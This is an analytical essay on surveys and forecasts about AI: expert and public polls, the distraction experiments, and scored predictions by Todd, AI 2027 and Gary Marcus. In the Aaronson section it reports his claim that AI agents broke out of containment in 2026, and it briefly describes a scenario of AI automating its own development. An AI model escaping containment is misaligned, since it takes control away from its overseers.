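AAAI has since tried something like the recorded debates. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduces a video discussion of perception and reality between Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus, the critic who called Apple's puzzle paper a knockout blow. None of the four works for a company that makes the leading LLMs. A debate about whether such companies exaggerate would test both sides better if the panel included someone from one of them.

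### Whether the respondents' "reality" has held up

There is no way to tell whether the 79 percent were right, because AAAI didn't ask them what they thought the reality was. AAAI got more specific answers elsewhere in the survey when it asked what share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques apply explicit rules to explicit statements, as a logic solver does. About 62 percent of those who answered put the minimum at half or more, and 25 percent at three quarters or more.

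Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that those estimates of how much symbolic technique human-level reasoning needs were too high. LLM agents found the Navier–Stokes argument, and the symbolic part was Lean's check of the finished proof. A respondent could count that check as part of reasoning because it guaranteed that the conclusion was right, but human-level reasoning can hardly require such a guarantee, since people reason without one. AAAI never defined how to measure percentages of technique, so nobody can say exactly how far off the estimates were.

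In another answer, 76 percent said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. The forecast has not yet been proved right or wrong, but it was easier to defend in March 2025 than after AI systems began settling famous open problems.

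The respondents' complaint about exaggeration has held up better. OpenAI made its mistaken claim about the ten Erdős problems seven months after the report. But AI was solving some open Erdős problems by January 2026, so a respondent who correctly saw a gap between claims and systems in 2025 could soon have an outdated view of what the systems could do.

Practitioners and the public also don't always differ in the direction AAAI assumed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. Both groups mostly denied that AI can be creative, but 74 percent of the public denied it strongly, compared with 32 percent of practitioners. If the practitioners are right, the public is underrating AI on this point. However, the sample was small, and Loakman and Lin recruited it through university mailing lists, social media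 and personal contacts. The two groups may also have meant different things by "creative", since a system can produce new ideas without intending anything by them.

### What researchers say about risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers to test whether a public debate led by a few powerful voices represents researchers' views. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, contrasts the survey answers with headlines about AI wiping out humanity and concludes that researchers in general aren't concerned about that threat.

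Whether surveys show that AI researchers are worried about risk depends on how the question is worded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 42 percent of AI experts agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must have agreed with both. In the 2022 metasurvey, 36 percent of NLP researchers thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some who disagreed said they would have agreed with a milder wording. A journalist could cite these surveys to report either that researchers are worried or that they aren't.

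Survey results also depend on the mix of respondents. On a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the statement that general intelligence is too far away to worry about. The other two groups of experts, academics and engineers, averaged around 3. A survey that reached many safety researchers would show far more concern than one that reached few, even if nobody's views had changed.

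The answers to the London survey are also old. The team collected them in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, more than a year and a half later.

### Falling expectations among scientists who use AI

In 2024 and 2025, the publisher Wiley surveyed researchers around the world about their use of AI. In 2024, respondents believed that AI already outperformed people in over half of the uses Wiley listed. In 2025, they believed this of less than a third, according to Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Over the same period, the share who used AI tools rose from 57 to 84 percent, and 85 percent of the more than 2,400 respondents in 2025 said AI had made them more efficient.

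Wiley presents this as researchers moving past hype as they gain experience. That is plausible, since people who use a tool every day notice its mistakes. But the change could also come from a different mix of respondents. Researchers who started using AI in 2025 may have been more doubtful about it from the start than early adopters were, which would have lowered the average even if no one lost confidence.

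The models improved between the two surveys, but researchers' opinion of them fell. If Wiley asked about the same uses both times, respondents either overrated AI in 2024 or underrated it in 2025. Only tests comparing AI with people on those uses could show which.

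## Polls and experiments on public understanding

American polls show that AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. Pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI or what they expect from it in twenty years, and seldom what current systems can do, so this gap doesn't show that the public misunderstands AI.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that Pew, an American polling organisation, ran in 2024. One covered 5,410 adults, recruited from randomly drawn home addresses and weighted to match the population. The other covered 1,013 people living in the United States who had written or presented work for at least one of 21 AI conferences.

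| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

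The two groups nearly agreed about false information and bias, which people could already see in the systems of 2024, but disagreed about benefits over the next 20 years, which nobody can check yet.

The experts' answers aren't a measure of the truth. Pew couldn't weight them because there are no definitive figures for the AI profession as a whole. The experts also differed among themselves, with 63 percent of the men expecting AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. Experts and the public may also both be right about their own prospects. An AI researcher can reasonably expect to gain from AI while a cashier expects to lose, and about three quarters of both the experts and the public thought AI would reduce the number of cashiers.

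The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer comparison from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts, 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42 percent of the public forecast that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so a career in AI is unlikely to explain why they were the most hopeful group.

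The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is more than twice as high. Americans probably hadn't become that much more hopeful. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that only 16 percent of adults in February expected AI to be good for society, while 31 percent answered "equally positive and negative" and 13 percent weren't sure. LEAP's public group also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, though the institute weights it to match the population. The gap between experts and public is 39 points in one survey and about 16 in the other, so quoting only one can make it look huge or modest.

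The public also expects slower progress than experts do. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 percent of cases and more in 21 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, and the public expected 10 percent. (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* misprints the experts' figure as 80 percent in its list of highlights but gives it correctly in the chapter.) In one exception, the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving a major mathematical problem by 2030, and OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026.

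Americans forecast slower progress than experts do, but they worry more. If company promises had persuaded the public, one would expect its forecasts to be faster than the experts'. Slower forecasts and greater worry are compatible, because a technology can eliminate someone's job without being spectacular.

### Concern in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government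 to keep AI under human control.

Pew had found 63 percent in February, but the one-point increase isn't evidence of a trend, because small changes in a question can move the answer by more than that. In a May 9–11 poll, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported results for a similar question of 71 percent among Democrats, 59 percent among independents and 66 percent among Republicans, which implies an overall share of about 65 percent.

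Someone can understand current models well and still think that companies are developing them too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) point out in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models had themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The poll measures a judgement about policy, so it can't show whether respondents overrate AI.

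Americans are more doubtful about AI than people in many other countries. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and 59 percent said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52 percent. Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic and those in North America and Europe among the most doubtful. American companies promote their chatbots in many of these countries, so the amount of promotion can't be the only influence on opinion.

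### What people know about the systems

Pollsters usually measure knowledge of AI by asking people how much they know. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2026. But people didn't feel better informed. In Quinnipiac University's polling (2026), 45 percent of Americans said in March 2026 that they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 47 percent the previous April.

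People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI are a poor guide to what they know. In a 2020 survey of Australians cited by Loakman and Lin, most respondents had an adequate working understanding of AI, even when they said they lacked knowledge. People can also err in the other direction, like the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A few survey questions have right answers. In February, Pew asked adults whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 10 percent weren't sure. In June, it asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 33 percent weren't sure, and a Pew summary says most Americans see China as ahead. The strongest public models in 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, so on that measure the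 common answer was wrong, though a respondent who was thinking of robots or factories could defend it.

When Pew asked what technology people thought of first, about three in ten named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. These associations are more realistic than critics of science-fiction coverage might fear, but they don't show what people believe the technology can do. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still not know whether it can write a working program.

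None of these polls tested that. A proper test would ask people which of a list of tasks a named model could do on a given date, then run the model on those tasks. It would also have to count overestimates and underestimates separately. If 30 percent of people overrated a model and 30 percent underrated it by the same amount, the average error would be zero even though most people were wrong.

Other questions have no right answer. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90 percent said no and 4 percent said yes, compared with 64 percent and 31 percent of practitioners. Explaining to the public how training works might change some minds, but the two groups also have different interests. Practitioners gain from easier access to data, some of which members of the public may have written.

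### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This advice rests on the claim that publicity for one danger makes people care less about the others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and others saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines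 in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. From Study 2 on, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, which would fall if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

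| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

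Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, narrowly missed the significance threshold and didn't reappear in Study 3, which was 60 percent larger. The average of the two studies, weighted by number of participants, is a drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Study 3's estimate and unadjusted p-value (0.45) imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

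The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further than the paper's title and treats the distraction claim as simply untrue. The post's title suggests that one worry about AI tends to come with another, which only Study 1 clearly supports. The post also criticizes Hoes for announcing the paper with the phrase "sci-fi doom". That criticism is fair, because the phrase belittles one of the two concerns she was comparing.

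Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence that stories about extinction had not replaced readers' ordinary worries by 2024.

### What five headlines can't show

Crowding out can also happen without any reader changing their mind. If a newspaper prints ten AI stories a week and three are about extinction, only seven can cover other topics unless it prints more. Hoes and Gilardi gave one group extra stories and compared it with a group that read none, so the extinction stories didn't replace stories about bias. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both.

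*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiment as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On those effects, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

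Even that argument needs several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out. For instance, talk of extinction has to increase investment in AI, and the investment has to draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Defending the distraction claim would require evidence about budgets or inspections, which surveys of readers can't provide.

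The other limit is that participants answered in the same session in which they read the headlines, so the experiment can't show whether effects fade or accumulate. If a single exposure lowered concern about bias by 0.02 points, a study of this size would not detect it. Fifty exposures would then lower concern by a full point if the effect lasted, and by almost nothing if it wore off within days. The control group had also lived through the open letters and headlines of 2023. Years of coverage may have affected both groups before the experiment began, and comparing them can't reveal that effect.

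### Other experiments with messages about AI

The group that read about AI's benefits comes closest to an audience for hype in these experiments. No group read an article arguing that AI can do very little, so the experiments did not test the effect of dismissal. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also measured responses closer to action, such as signing a petition for responsible AI development and supporting regulation, but the published article concentrates on the distraction question.

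Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages to check this. If they are right, extinction stories compete weakly for public attention and are less likely to crowd out other concerns. Several of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have reason to study which messages work but little reason to ask whether those messages leave people with accurate beliefs.

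A public debate gives people longer and more balanced exposure to the subject than five headlines do, and is closer to how they form considered opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at Harvard University on how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, and compared the changes among people who knew the subject well and people who didn't. But the audience chose to attend, and a before-and-after comparison has no control group of people who didn't attend, so a shift could come from the arguments, the mood in the room or being asked the same question twice.

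Loakman and Lin cite research by Bellaiche and colleagues showing that people rate content lower when they believe AI made it, whatever its actual qualities. A label alone can lead people to underrate content, without any argument from critics.

### Why a trend in the polls isn't proof of media influence

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 percent. Newspapers published far more about AI in those months, and more of it was about danger. This coverage may have contributed to the rise, but the timing alone does not show that it did. The table combines figures from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) with responses to Pew's question about how much people had heard about AI.

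| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | 26% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 33% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 40% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 48% |

The dates are one problem. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the 2022 survey as running from December 12 to 18, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the next one as starting on July 31, 2023. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, companies released stronger models, and well-known researchers warned of extinction. Any of these could have raised concern without help from exaggerated reporting, and the poll can't separate them. (Pew also worded the question differently in 2021, so the safest comparison starts in 2022.)

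After 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 15 points and chatbot use grew from about a third of adults to about half, but overall concern did not change. This makes it harder to explain concern by the amount of publicity, because concern should then have kept rising.

Although the total stayed flat, concern also changed sharply within age groups. From 2023 to 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A single wave of hype or alarm can't easily push two age groups in opposite directions. Perhaps they read different things, or young people were reacting to their own job prospects. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, while among those aged 50 to 64 it rose from 69 to 72 percent.

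Public opinion can also shape news coverage, since editors print stories about what already worries their readers. Pollsters could better judge whether coverage changes opinion by interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording where each of them gets news. They could then compare people whose usual sources covered an AI story with similar people whose sources did not.

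## Forecasts scored against what happened

Polls record what people expect from AI, and anyone can check those expectations once enough time has passed. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by the fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about the cold war and what would follow. He began systematically collecting and scoring experts' forecasts.

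Dated forecasts are the fairest test of enthusiasts and sceptics because both must commit to an answer before they know the outcome and are then scored by the same rule, regardless of who pays them or how excited they sound.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored if it was recorded beforehand and specifies a deadline and an event that outsiders can check. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either then or "in the near future". That forecast can't be scored because it has no clear deadline.

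In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it, according to the website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. The win came after 39 years instead of 10, so progress went at about a quarter of the pace they predicted.

Forecasters who give probabilities can be scored more finely. A common measure is the Brier score,

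score = (p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. It happened in July 2025, so their score on that question is 0.95, close to the worst possible.

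Judging the superforecasters takes many questions, because events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times, and one bad score doesn't make a bad forecaster. They were also working with old information. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the 80 superforecasters, who took part alongside 89 experts, stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

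### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared many forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He drew on his own published predictions, the LEAP panel's forecasts, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, a scenario called *AI 2027*, and statements by company leaders.

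| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
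| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Task length is the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low.

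Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but in Todd's judgement only a little. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. That error can be large as a ratio, since a leader whose six months turned into 18 predicted three times the real pace. But that leader was wrong by only one year, while the median researcher was wrong about the maths problem by 28 years.

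The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years for that problem to be solved, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came after 21 months. A median date means the forecaster saw an even chance of the event coming sooner, so an early arrival is a bad miss only if the forecaster gave early dates a very low probability. Todd did so, putting the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 percent. That gives a Brier score of 0.86, and he calls the estimate "woefully off".

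Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also wrongly expected benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points. On a steady exponential trend, a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent would later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12.

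Todd has a stake in how the forecasts are judged, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. But he publicly scored his own misses, and other people can look up most of the measures in his comparison. A more serious limitation is that the questions overlap. The same burst of progress in reasoning models raised scores in both maths and programming, so a miss in each is closer to one miss than to two independent ones.

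Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median was also nearly right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It was about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. These forecasts looked ahead about a year or less, which probably made them more accurate.

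Not all of Todd's evidence points to underestimation. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. An earlier study published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, numbers of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters will therefore tend to look too cautious in a tournament made up mostly of benchmark questions.

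### An enthusiasts' scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known aggressive forecast, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and reach superintelligence. Critics often treat the title as the predicted date, but the team has since explained that it considered 2027 the single most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give more than half of the probability to all the later years combined.

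Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, what the scenario put into 12 months takes about 18. They got this figure by grouping predictions by type. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. They graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, but their main figure was one of the less flattering ones. They later raised it to about 75 percent as more data came in.

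Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts and estimates that, overall, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario was too fast on most measures but too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year as of September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

### Two lists that seem to contradict Todd

By September 4, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks, and only one had come true. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

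Five forecasts are too few to estimate how often such forecasts come true. Even if they were a random sample, one hit in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The sample is also not random, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions". Predictions usually get attention by being extreme, and in any field extreme predictions mostly fail.

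The deadlines also affect which forecasts have been settled, because the ones that fall due first are mostly the most impatient. All five settled forecasts were about something AI would do by a given date, so none could have shown that a forecaster expected progress to be too slow. LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away is listed as pending and can't come true for years. The median researcher's forecast of 2054 isn't on the list.

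Grading rules can also change what a forecast was about. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger graded this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows the advice was bad, but not whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which Hinton had called obvious. The grade may be too generous for the single hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, because a person may take a bet for its good odds without thinking the event likely.

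The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions goes further in the same direction. It marks each entry as open or falsified, with no category for predictions that came true. Many entries are fair, such as Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. But the site gave Ng's "near future" a deadline of 2021 and then marked his forecast as falsified. It did the same with a statement by Mark Zuckerberg that began "One of our goals", which isn't a forecast.

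Such a list and a comparison like Todd's can both be accurate. Suppose that in 2024, 100 researchers forecast when AI will solve a certain problem. Ten say by the end of 2025, and the other 90 name years after 2030. AI solves it in mid-2026. An archive of failed predictions would list the ten researchers who were too optimistic. A comparison with the median would show that the group's forecast was more than four years too late.

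Something similar happened with the Millennium problems. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list that grades forecasts from both camps, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve one in 2025. The list correctly marks it false, though an OpenAI system did solve one about eight months after the deadline. McLau's miss is recorded under his name, while the other forecast, which missed by 28 years, is a survey median not attributed to any individual.

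The lists and Todd mostly agree about company leaders, whose forecasts were too early. They disagree about AI forecasting as a whole because the lists contain few forecasts by cautious people. A fair record would include every forecast on a question, even the dull ones, and report how far off each one was as well as whether it came true.

### Gary Marcus's forecasts

Sceptics' forecasts should be scored the same way, and Gary Marcus has made more public predictions than most. Marcus (2026) reviewed his record in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on November 13. Some of his warnings are about money and others are about what the systems can do, so the two kinds need separate scores.

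Since August 2023 Marcus has warned that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He argued that because companies were using similar methods and data, OpenAI would lose its lead, no company would have much protection from competitors, prices would fall, and profits would be hard to make. These parts of the forecast have held up well. Three years later, prices are lower, there is more competition, and the companies have never been reliably profitable. Marcus attributes the one exception, a quarter at Anthropic, to subsidies. Anthropic's $65 billion also suggests that OpenAI's lead was not secure.

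The "dud" prediction has held up less well. Two companies have reached a combined revenue rate of $100 billion, sooner than superforecasters expected. Todd can be right that people underestimated revenue while Marcus is right that profits haven't arrived.

Marcus acknowledges that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He now thinks the end is near, and cites six-month falls of 29 percent in the share price of Nvidia and 54 percent in that of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He connects this partly to a change of leadership at Nvidia, which he had not forecast. The 2023 warning also had no deadline, so no amount of time without a crash could prove it wrong.

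The evidence for Marcus's technical warning is weaker. He says that he predicted LLMs would be unreliable, and that "a raft of studies" finding no return on investment seems to confirm it. But a company can fail to profit from a reliable tool if, for example, it never changes how its staff work. People have also used such studies loosely, as they did with MIT NANDA's 95 percent figure. A test of reliability would count a named model's errors on a set of tasks.

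Marcus has made better technical forecasts elsewhere. In 2025 he said that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, with perhaps one task passed. But when Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

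The largest count of Marcus's claims comes from davegoldblatt, who extracted 2,218 testable ones from 474 posts published since May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT grade them as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and was most accurate in specific technical criticism. Many such criticisms describe existing models, which are easier to be right about than the next model. The grading also came before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

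In 2022, Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that newer models had quickly stopped making most of the mistakes on Gary Marcus's lists. Marcus accepted that the models had got better at any given example, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He could be right, but to score that claim, he would have to say in advance what result would show that the problem had been solved.

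### Aaronson's charge and a reply

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accuses doubters of never checking their forecasts against what happened. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he describes a "neverending shell game" in which a sceptic says that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, that nobody denied it, and that the time to worry will be when it does some further thing. When AI does that thing, the sceptic names another.

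Aaronson's evidence is his memory of what sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say twenty years ago. They said that a dangerous AI wouldn't appear without warning, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both things happened in the summer of 2026. He now says he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and asks why others haven't changed their minds too.

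This is a charge of goalpost shifting, but Aaronson quotes no sceptic who set a test in writing and then disowned it. In the 2024 survey, AI researchers thought AI was decades away from solving a Millennium problem, so anyone in the field who now says the result was to be expected is probably misremembering. The survey doesn't show that they had agreed on what such a result would mean.

The best reply accepts the results but disputes what follows from them. Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to the sceptics, rejects the claims that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" or about to hit a wall. In his view, the sceptics' best arguments show, at most, that AI will improve itself more slowly, surpass people more unevenly and change the world more gradually than enthusiasts expect. He grants that none of these arguments is decisive. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a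 sudden transformation of the whole world would be extraordinary.

Some invented numbers show how a sceptic can take the evidence seriously and remain a sceptic. Suppose she gives a 5 percent chance to a very fast transformation. She thinks AI had a 50 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2026 if that view is right, and a 5 percent chance if it's wrong. After the proof, her probability should be

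(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

A sceptic who started at 5 percent should now think the fast view about seven times as likely as before, but still more likely false than true. Aaronson's complaint is justified against a sceptic who stays at 5 percent.

Sceptics can also turn their reasons into forecasts. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, starts from the Navier–Stokes result and questions whether anyone should project the trend forward, since learning gets harder the more you know. If that limits AI, the length of tasks that models can do should start to grow more slowly. So far its growth has sped up. Williams reports that it doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

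### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI much closer because of METR's assessment of how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had already changed its mind more than once. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Many others had become more cautious that year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that people had hoped training on maths and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make models better at messier work, but this mostly didn't happen.

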